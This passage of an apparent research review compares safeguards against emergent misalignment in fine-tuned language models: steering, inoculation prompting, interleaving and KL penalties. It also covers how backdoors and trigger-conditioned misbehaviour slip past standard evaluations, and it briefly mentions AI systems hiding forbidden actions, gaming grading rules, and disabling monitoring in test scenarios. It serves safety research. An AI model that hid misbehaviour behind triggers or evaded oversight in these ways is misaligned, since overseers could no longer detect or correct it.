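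The study treats it as a good result when a model still learns the narrow bad behavior, because a safeguard that kept the model from learning anything would also prevent emergent misalignment. The narrow score measures whether the model still learns the behavior in its training data.

The five safeguards include preventive steering with a malice direction and inoculation prompting with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." A third, interleaving, adds ordinary examples to the harmful data. The last two penalize the trained model for moving away from the original. LDIFS measures the distance between the two models' activations, and the KL penalty compares their predictions.

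### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{KL}(\theta,\theta_0).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $p(v)$ and $p_0(v)$ are the probabilities that the new and the original model assign to token $v$ at some point in a text, the usual form is

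$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_0(v)} .$$

It is zero when the two models make the same predictions.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If training raises the probability of one from 0.40 to 0.60, the divergence is about 0.08. An increase from 0.01 to 0.90 gives a divergence of about 3.8. The divergence is the same whether the token belongs to harmful legal advice or to a correct answer in a language the model barely knew. The penalty therefore discourages large changes in general, including good ones.

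### Choosing examples to interleave

The simplest form of interleaving adds a random sample of helpful answers to harmless requests, here from a public collection called WildGuardMix. Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to choose the examples. They first made several models misaligned on purpose and then looked for answers that these models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. For an example $d$, let $\mathcal L_{\hat\theta}(d)$ be the aligned model's average loss per token of the answer and $\overline{\mathcal L}_{mis}(d)$ the mean of the same loss over the misaligned models. The score is

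$$s_d=\frac{\overline{\mathcal L}_{mis}(d)-\mathcal L_{\hat\theta}(d)}{\mathcal L_{\hat\theta}(d)+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps short answers with a very low loss from dominating the ranking. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, an answer with a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5, while an answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.2 scores only 0.1. A model that becomes malicious will predict high-scoring answers badly, so including them in the training data raises the training loss of the malicious solution.

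Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made the models' answers to general questions less coherent, so the best variant (Interleaving++ in the paper, selected interleaving here) removes answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

The misaligned models used for scoring were not trained on the dataset under test. When that dataset was insecure code, for example, they had been trained on legal, medical and security advice. The selection therefore had to work on a kind of harmful data those models had not been trained on, so this part of the trial is a modest test on a held-out shift.

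### Results for the 7B model

The table gives averages over the four datasets, calculated from the study's results. Every interleaving row uses 5 percent added data.

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers in the training field (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning without a safeguard | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
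| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving with the model's own answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |

Preventive steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6 percent, and selected interleaving by 94.3 percent. Steering produced fewer incoherent answers, but it also kept the models from learning much of the narrow behavior. On the legal data, the rate of misaligned legal answers fell from 22.7 to 3.9 percent with steering and only to 21.7 percent with selected interleaving. On the insecure code, however, steering left the narrow behavior almost unchanged, at 51.3 percent compared with 51.6.

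Losing the legal behavior counts against steering only if the developer wanted to keep it. A company that doesn't want its model to give bad legal advice would welcome the loss. Giving harmful legal advice is itself malicious, so a malice direction may account for both the bad legal advice and the broader misalignment. The result suggests that this direction can't separate them. Interleaving can, apparently because the added examples show good behavior on ordinary questions without contradicting the legal answers. But a model trained this way has learned to behave differently in different contexts, which is also how conditional misalignment arises.

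Interleaving selected examples did better than interleaving random ones on all four datasets, but random examples provided most of the protection. They reduced emergent misalignment by about 87 percent on average and didn't require misaligned models, concept directions or access to activations.

### Settings chosen on the test questions

Kaczér and colleagues tried four or five settings for most methods and chose one for each by weighing the measures against each other. The tuning results in their appendix use the same general questions as the final comparison. For preventive steering, LDIFS and selected interleaving, the final scores are identical to the tuning scores for the chosen settings, so they are the same results. Because these questions represent the shift that the safeguards are supposed to handle, using them to choose settings is a form of oracle selection.

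That can't explain a drop from about 19 percent to 1, but it matters for ranking the best methods, because steering and selected interleaving differ by only about 0.2 points. Each score also comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The paper gives two results for the same KL setting on the legal data, 2.2 percent in the main comparison and 3.0 percent in the tuning tables, and they differ by more than the two leading methods do.

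The choice of steering strength also affected how much of the narrow behavior steering appeared to remove. Kaczér and colleagues used a strength of 5, the highest they tried, because it reduced emergent misalignment the most. On the medical data, a strength of 1.5 would have kept nearly all of the narrow behavior (49.5 percent, compared with 51.7 without steering) while still reducing emergent misalignment from 19.8 to 1.5 percent. No tested strength did this on the legal data, where even a strength of 1 reduced the narrow behavior to 13.7 percent and left emergent misalignment at 9.5 percent. Selected interleaving was better on both measures.

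The KL penalty shows the same dependence on the data. With $\lambda=0.03$ instead of the paper's 0.1, emergent misalignment from insecure code fell from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and the narrow behavior stayed at 50.2 percent. On the legal data, the same penalty left emergent misalignment at 18.4 percent. A provider that must use one setting for every customer's data couldn't take advantage of the good result on code.

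Tuning was also unequal. The tuning tables cover several strengths of steering and several amounts of added data, but only one prompt for inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues had found that the prompt's content matters a great deal, so a prompt that described subtly harmful legal advice might have done better. Interleaving with the model's own answers, by contrast, had an advantage, because its scores in the main 7B results are those of the run with 20 percent added data, although the paper gives 5 percent for all variants. The table above uses the 5 percent run.

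GPT-4o-mini's ratings are another possible source of error. When Kaczér and colleagues re-rated a subset of the answers with GPT-4o, the scores shifted but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

### The same settings in a larger model

Kaczér and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the 7B model when they tested the 32B model. This test is somewhat cleaner because they had not chosen the settings using the 32B model's results, although the questions were the same. The table again shows averages over the four datasets, with 5 percent added data for interleaving.

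| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers in the training field (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a safeguard | 30.3 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Random interleaving | 5.2 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
| Interleaving with the model's own answers | 5.1 | 1.8 | 42.9 |
| Selected interleaving | 4.5 | 7.7 | 40.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 4.5 | 6.1 | 31.7 |
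| KL penalty | 2.8 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13.1 |

Preventive steering now clearly reduced emergent misalignment the most, but it also blocked even more of the narrow behavior, cutting the rate of misaligned medical answers from 64.3 to 3.2 percent. Inoculation prompting, which had done poorly in the 7B model, reduced emergent misalignment about as much as selected interleaving did.

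The case for selecting examples is weaker here. Random interleaving did slightly better than selected interleaving on the legal and security data, and ordinary prompts with the model's own answers gave almost the same protection with far fewer incoherent replies. But with 50 percent added data, selected interleaving beat random interleaving on all four datasets and reduced emergent misalignment to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent. A larger model may need more than 5 percent added data, although that makes training more expensive.

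### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards would impair fine-tuning for customers whose data are harmless. They built an arithmetic task in which familiar symbols have new meanings. In one version, the plus and multiplication signs are swapped, so 4 + 2 is 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model solved 30.0 percent of these problems. With the KL penalty, it solved none. The other safeguards did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or somewhat better.

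The KL penalty did no such damage on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of the answers exactly right. Fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6 percent, or 44.6 with the penalty. Preventive steering scored highest, at 48.8 percent, and over five runs it averaged 48.9 percent, compared with 40.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why adding a malice direction would help a model learn Faroese. They suggest that it may reduce overfitting, in which case a random vector might help as much.

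The results were very different in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the better ones. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B version of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 school math problems, with three random seeds for each method.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without a safeguard | 90.7 |
| With steering at strength 1 | 66.0 |
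| With steering at strength 5 | 38.3 |
| With a KL penalty of 0.1 | 87.7 |
| With a KL penalty of 1.0 | 61.3 |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0 |
| With 5 percent interleaving | 91.3 |

Weak steering prevented the model from improving, and strong steering made it much worse than before. This is likely because supervised fine-tuning provides the correct answers, while a model in reinforcement learning has to produce them itself. If the added vector keeps the model from writing correct solutions, training has little to reinforce. The inoculation prompt also asked for evil behavior but did no harm here, so a malicious instruction alone can't be the cause.

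The standard deviation across seeds was about 10 points for both steering strengths, so steering clearly hurt performance, but how much is uncertain. The paper also gives the size of the test set as 100 problems in one place and 1,319 in another. The experiment measured only math, so it shows how much each safeguard hurts math performance in reinforcement learning, but not how well it prevents misalignment there.

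Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected interleaving is the best method overall, but the evidence indicates that preventive steering is at least as good at suppressing broad misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, and better in the larger model. Interleaving's advantage is that it interferes less with other learning. Most of that advantage comes from adding ordinary data at all, and the evidence that choosing the data carefully adds much more is weaker.

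### Training on a model's descriptions of itself

Other kinds of added data might work better than general instructions. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested self-reports, a model's answers to questions about itself, in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They noticed that fine-tuning on harmful data often disturbs these answers. When they asked a misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times, it often failed to name its real developer and gave many different descriptions of itself. They suspected that training on consistent self-reports might protect the model's usual character.

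They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes that had also caused misalignment in Tan and colleagues' experiments, and compared self-reports with ordinary interleaved data and with inoculation prompting. They averaged misalignment over the eight general questions, a test of truthfulness and two scenarios in which the model could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. Self-reports gave lower average misalignment than either alternative. Self-reports and inoculation prompting mostly improved different parts of the score, and combining them worked better than either alone.

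At the highest share, self-reports made up a third of the training data, increasing the number of examples by 50 percent, while inoculation prompting added none. The model trained with both safeguards also learned fewer of the unpopular tastes, although its preferences remained less mainstream than those of the original GPT-4.1. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, interleaving let models learn their narrow tasks almost completely, so a fair comparison would have to measure both how well each method limits unwanted generalization and how much of the intended training the model still learns.

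The result also covers only one dataset and one model. Self-modeling interventions worked less well when Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code. That training had left the model's descriptions of itself mostly unchanged, so there may have been less damage for self-reports to prevent. This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of two datasets.

In another experiment, they trained misaligned models to recognize the models' own writing, hoping to restore their original character. For GPT-4.1, this reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to almost the original model's 0.03, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. All four kinds of data brought misalignment down to between 0.05 and 0.08. Without the three simpler controls, the recovery would have looked like evidence that self-recognition played a special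 role.

The results changed when the extra training came before the harmful data instead of after it. Self-recognition was then the only kind of extra training that improved all four measures for GPT-4.1. In one case with Qwen2.5-32B, training on correct advice first made the later misalignment worse. Self-recognition prevented misalignment most consistently across the three models tested, although it was not the best in every case.

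### Steering with the opposite sign

Tagade and colleagues did not include preventive steering in their comparison of safeguards. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested steering the opposite way during training. They fine-tuned a 7B Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice while subtracting a direction associated with misaligned answers. The share of misaligned answers to general questions was 24.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.7 percent with the direction subtracted. The increase appeared with all three random seeds, while random directions of the same length gave rates between 15.5 and 19.4 percent.

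This supports the usual explanation of preventive steering. In the earlier example with two numbers, fitting the training data required a component of 6 along the unwanted direction. If the developer subtracts 4 during training, the model has to raise its own component to 10, and it keeps that component when the steering ends. A developer who subtracts malice during training, expecting the same effect as subtracting it from a finished model, could therefore make the model more malicious.

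Removing the direction from a finished model helped. Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction of a 32B model, which had become misaligned through training on medical advice, from its own activations, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Removing the direction they had found after training on insecure code did not help. The directions from their four harmful datasets overlapped only partly, so a direction that works against one kind of training may not work against another. However, the malice direction of Kaczér and colleagues worked for all four of their datasets.

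Drake and Eberstadt also found that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can matter as much as a safeguard. When a 32B model was trained on insecure code, its misalignment rate was 3.4 percent with LoRA and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice led to a rate of about 22 percent, so it isn't a general remedy. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA for their harmful datasets, so their ranking might not hold for full fine-tuning.

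Inoculation prompting looked stronger in this study than in the earlier comparison. It reduced misalignment after training on insecure code from 4.75 percent to zero, whereas Kaczér and colleagues reduced it from 4.2 to 1.6 percent with the same kind of data and a model of the same size. The studies differ in several ways, including which Qwen2.5 prompt format they used, so the inoculation prompt may not be the reason for the gap. But a baseline whose results vary this much between studies needs careful tuning before anyone claims to have beaten it.

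Kaczér and colleagues did not test concept ablation, but their review of earlier work mentions a strong result for it. The method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32B coding model and about sixfold in another model. Interleaving was tested in different experiments, so these numbers don't show whether concept ablation would beat it.

### Detecting concepts and auditing models

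Interpretability-guided fine-tuning depends on tools that can detect a concept or change a model's behavior. Simple baselines do well at these tasks too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual neurons could replace sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors, all of which require some training. A researcher can read the passages that activate a neuron most and use the neuron directly as a detector. Each neuron also adds a fixed vector to the model's activations whenever it is active, and the researcher can use that vector for steering.

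The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A developer who already has labeled examples of an unwanted behavior should probably start with an ordinary classifier when filtering data or shaping a reward. Neurons are more attractive when no labels exist. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

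A method from Anthropic also had its clearest success in auditing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They asked AI agents to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions beat the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Interleaving can't provide this information because it changes a model without revealing what the model has learned.

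Two leading interpretability teams have moved toward practical uses of this kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now tries to directly solve safety problems where interpretability has a comparative advantage. Under that standard, a feature-based training method would have to offer something that simpler methods don't.

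Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behavior.

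The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which is the goal closest to interpretability-guided fine-tuning. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and may change a model's behavior only in narrow contexts. The team already monitors models with tools that translate activations into text, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

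## Tests with cues from the training data

The eight general questions in the earlier comparisons are about boredom, money and ruling the world. They are unlike requests for code or legal advice, so they can show whether the effects of harmful training have spread to other subjects. But a model can also pass if it has learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles its training context, which is called conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested for this by adding cues from the training data to the same questions. With the right cue, models that had seemed repaired gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to their training.

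### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary requests. They asked each model the eight questions both without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. That prompt doesn't mention security or harm, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

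| Insecure code in the training data | System prompt | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o (%) | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | None | Below 0.4 | Below 2.1 |
| 20% | Python format | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Python format | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Replacing a tenth of the insecure code with ordinary chat made both models look almost harmless on the standard questions. But when the format resembled code, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, even with four fifths of the insecure code replaced. Mixing in chat probably reduces conditional misalignment somewhat. In an earlier test with coding cues, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65 percent of the time, although that test may have used different prompts.

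On average, models trained on a larger share of insecure code gave more misaligned answers with the Python prompt. But on some questions, including one that offers to grant the model a single wish, the rate peaked at a middling share and then fell. The drop persisted when Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who checked only one of these questions could mistake a worse mixture for a better one.

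Interleaving, the least demanding effective safeguard in the previous section, also mixes harmless data into harmful data. As Dubiński and colleagues point out, a model trained this way may therefore score well on standard questions and still be conditionally misaligned. Selecting the added examples carefully might help, but the standard questions alone can't show whether it does.

The harmful and harmless examples differed in almost every way in the code experiment, but in only one way in a second experiment. Its training data were recipes, and a recipe contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if it was for fish or seafood. The rule "poison the fish dishes" therefore fits every example, much as a rule based on background fits the sharp photographs of cows and camels.

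Models trained on these recipes gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Dubiński and colleagues then rewrote the questions to mention the sea. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent of the time when asked about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. These three questions were selected from eight, and the rates are much lower than for code. But nothing in the recipes concerned boredom or money, so the model had learned something broader than writing poisonous fish recipes. It scored the same as the original model on a test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

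### Good behavior taught afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the finished model on good answers. Dubiński and colleagues did this with models already trained on insecure code alone. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions about 0.1 percent of the time. With the Python prompt, the rate was 0.41 percent, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and most of these were responses to two of the eight questions. Some conditional misalignment remained, but far less than after mixing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the amounts of data and the order of training differed.

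Good behavior taught in one kind of situation may not carry over to another. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose work Dubiński and colleagues review, studied models that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat conversations removed the misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

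Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found a similar gap in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehavior improved their scores on that test but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas resembled the test much less, yet it reduced the model's misbehavior on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. If the training data resemble the test, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to handle that kind of case. Training on advice could improve the score only if it generalized, so its success is more informative.

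### Prompts that undo an inoculation

Inoculation prompting leaves behind an obvious cue, the inoculation prompt itself. Less obviously, harmless prompts can work as cues too.

In the mildest case, users in the training data ask for insecure code for a good reason, such as a lesson on security. GPT-4.1 trained on these data passed the standard questions, as Betley and colleagues' models had. But when Dubiński and colleagues placed each question inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3 percent of answers misaligned.

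After training on insecure code with a more typical inoculation prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," GPT-4.1 again seemed safe when tested without a system prompt. But it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as truth-seeking or as a direct, honest assistant. These descriptions didn't cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The highest rate of misaligned answers from the inoculated models was 31 percent, across a set of system prompts that included the inoculation prompt itself.

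One dataset contains 90 answers that match facts from Hitler's biography without naming him. The 90 questions all ask for the same unusual answer format, and they are mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler as its name 31 percent of the time when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The persona largely disappeared in nine of them, and the researchers left the tenth out of the later tests.

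Restoring the instruction brought the persona back in nearly 100 percent of answers, so the inoculated models did much worse with this cue than the uninoculated models had done without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and a 90 percent effect on others, though the models differed only in their random seed. A second inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only closely similar prompts brought it back. The number of hidden cues evidently depends heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt.

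Models don't need ordinary examples of good behavior to learn to misbehave mainly when a trigger is present, at least when the harmful data are strong enough to cause misalignment by themselves. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tested this by training three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful answers, each accompanied by a trigger phrase. The misalignment rate was 0 to 1 percent without the trigger and 12.2 to 22.8 percent with it. Rephrasing the trigger made little difference.

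### On-policy data and reasoning traces

Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, but unlike in these experiments, Claude learns from its own answers (on-policy data) and writes out its reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues approximated both conditions using supervised fine-tuning on trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, always with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers.

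With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6 percent misaligned answers to the general questions after training on its own wrong answers (on-policy data), compared with 21.6 percent after training on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. Prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect after on-policy training. One explanation is that a model's own answers are already likely under the prompt that produced them, so the model has less to learn from them. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but it hardly helped Qwen3-32B.

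For reasoning, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from Qwen3-32B and tested it with the inoculation prompt.

| Training answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4 |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3 |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1 |

They suggest that the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. That could account for the last step in the table, but about four fifths of the improvement occurred without any reasoning text in the training data. That part may have come from differences in the answers themselves or from the empty tags left where the reasoning had been. Every model also answered the test questions with reasoning turned off. For the model trained on full reasoning, this added another difference between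 training and test, and such differences alone can lower misalignment.

### Irrelevant training prompts

If training can tie a trait to the presence of a fixed prompt, any fixed prompt might have this effect, whatever its content. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) tested this in seven set-ups from two earlier papers on inoculation prompting. The control replaces the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. An irrelevant prompt doesn't make the bad behavior less surprising, so any suppression it causes must come from something else, most plausibly the prompt's presence in training and absence in the test.

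The table gives their own ratings of the evidence. The wanted trait is the one a developer would like to keep. In the misalignment set-ups, this is the narrow behavior that the model is trained to produce.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Inoculation also reduced the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | No | Strong |
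| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Cheating on a stated grading rule | Moderate | Strong |
| Programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasion in online debates | Moderate | Moderate |

In a few experiments, irrelevant prompts achieved a significant fraction of the inoculation prompt's effect, and at most they matched it. But in the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalize more. Switching between two harmless system prompts could also change the results. When tested with "You are a helpful assistant", models trained on insecure code showed clearly less emergent misalignment if they had been trained with Qwen's default prompt than if they had been trained with the test prompt. Such details might explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies of inoculation prompting.

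To reduce the mismatch, Riché and Warncke trained with thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that no fixed wording could serve as a cue. For the pairs of styles, this restored most of the wanted trait with little increase in the unwanted one. In most of the other set-ups the unwanted trait returned as well, and for insecure code the protection disappeared. These results are consistent with the mismatch having a large effect, but they don't measure its size, because rephrasing may also weaken the inoculation itself.

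Some successful inoculation prompts also described everything there was to learn from the data. For example, when a prompt asks for harmful medical advice and the training data consists of harmful medical advice, the training loss has little room to fall, so the model learns little of anything. A low rate of misalignment is then not evidence that the method separated what the model should learn from what it shouldn't.

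The replication has substantial limits. Each point in its plots comes from a single training run, and the models were relatively weak. In the medical set-up, Riché and Warncke measured the narrow behavior on the training examples themselves. The programming set-up produced no statistically significant misalignment to suppress. In the persuasion set-up, the untrained model scored about 0.32, compared with 0.08 in the original study. Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as its inventors described, and that the mismatch explains an unknown part of the effect.

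### Predicting which prompts bring a behavior back

A developer can't try every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to revive the suppressed behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that a prompt is more likely to do so when it puts the model into an activation state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and that similar wording is an incomplete guide. The similarity in activations might explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can work as a cue, since "adopt an unexpected character" and its negation may produce similar states.

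This use of internal measurements doesn't change training. A developer could rank thousands of candidate prompts by their similarity to a known starting point, such as an inoculation prompt they wrote, and test the top of the list. A developer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident has no such starting point, so they couldn't rank prompts this way.

Other researchers have tried to leave fewer cues in the first place. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute backdoors (hidden conditions that trigger a behavior) to attaching one prompt to all the training examples, which doesn't specify when each trait should appear. They propose a stratified version of inoculation prompting, meant to narrow these backdoors and preserve the wanted traits.

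Inoculation adapters avoid the prompt altogether. If $W$ stands for the original weights, $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ for the frozen adapter that carries the unwanted trait and $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ for the weights trained on the real data, the method of Riché and colleagues has two stages:

$$\text{training: } W+\Delta_{\text{bad}}+\Delta_{\text{task}},\qquad \text{use: } W+\Delta_{\text{task}} .$$

No user can type the missing adapter into a prompt, which is a reason to expect fewer cues.

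Some prompts raise an unwanted trait in any model, including one that nobody has fine-tuned. To correct for this, Riché and colleagues define the strength of a cue $p$ by comparison with a neutral prompt $n$:

$$\big[U_{\text{trained}}(p)-U_{\text{trained}}(n)\big]-\big[U_{\text{original}}(p)-U_{\text{original}}(n)\big],$$

where $U$ is how often or how strongly the unwanted trait appears. For GPT-4o and the 20 percent mix of insecure code, the Python prompt has a strength of about 22 points, because the original model gave no misaligned answers with or without it.

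Riché and colleagues tested cues in three set-ups, two of which used reckless advice about extreme sports. Some cues negated the inoculation prompt ("You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice"), some copied its sentence structure, some reused its key words, and some described a related job, such as selling sports equipment. All four kinds revived the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting. After training with a plain adapter, none raised the trait above the original model's level. An AI agent that searched for harmful prompts over many conversations also found none that made adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a search can miss such prompts. Prompts that openly asked for the trait still produced it.

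They also ran the equivalent of the irrelevant-prompt control. An adapter with random weights gave about the same results as no safeguard. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, but it suppressed the unwanted one much less than the right adapter did. So some of the benefit may come from a mismatch here too, though apparently not most of it.

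The plain adapter protected against cues but, averaged over nine set-ups, kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventive steering did. Variants that learn when to weaken the adapter kept more of the trait but lost some of that protection. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is uncertain how much adapters improve on the best alternatives.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

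*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding harmless examples to harmful ones can strengthen their effect, rather than dilute it as developers usually expect. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started from the same weights as the model that wrote it. A second copy, trained on only these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72.0 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training steps on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

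The same thing happened without a hidden signal from another model. After training on 600 requests from a user named Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an outdated American name, Qwen3-8B wrote like a 19th-century writer in 8.1 percent of its answers to him. When the training data also included 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with current names, it did so in 71.9 percent of its answers to Michael.

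The experiment closest to real safety practice used inoculation prompting. In the harmful examples, a model gamed the rule used to grade its answers, under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when tested with that prompt, about as often as the untrained model. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 80 percent of the examples with ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change, so the usual evaluation would have missed the increase.

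They explain this with a regression model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model predicts the strength of a trait as $a+0.5\,b$ when it sees both the task and the trigger, and as $a$ when it sees only the task. The factor is 0.5 because the trigger is a weaker signal. If every training example contains both and shows the trait fully, the weights must satisfy $a+0.5\,b=1$. Regularization penalizes large weights, and the smallest that satisfy this are $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$. The task then accounts for most of the prediction, and on an unrelated question the trigger contributes only $0.5\times0.4=0.2$. Adding examples of the same task without the trigger or the trait requires $a=0$, so $b$ must be 2 and the trigger contributes the full 1 wherever it appears.

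The clean data provide what domain generalization requires, a second source in which one feature changes while the other stays the same. The model correctly learns from this contrast that the trait depends on the trigger, but the result is a backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets built for the purpose. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce it and tended to weaken the trait. This is encouraging for developers who interleave general chat data, but less so for those who add corrected versions of the harmful examples. It also means that testing a suspicious dataset alone can miss the effect it will have as part of a larger one.

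### Steering and ablation under the same cues

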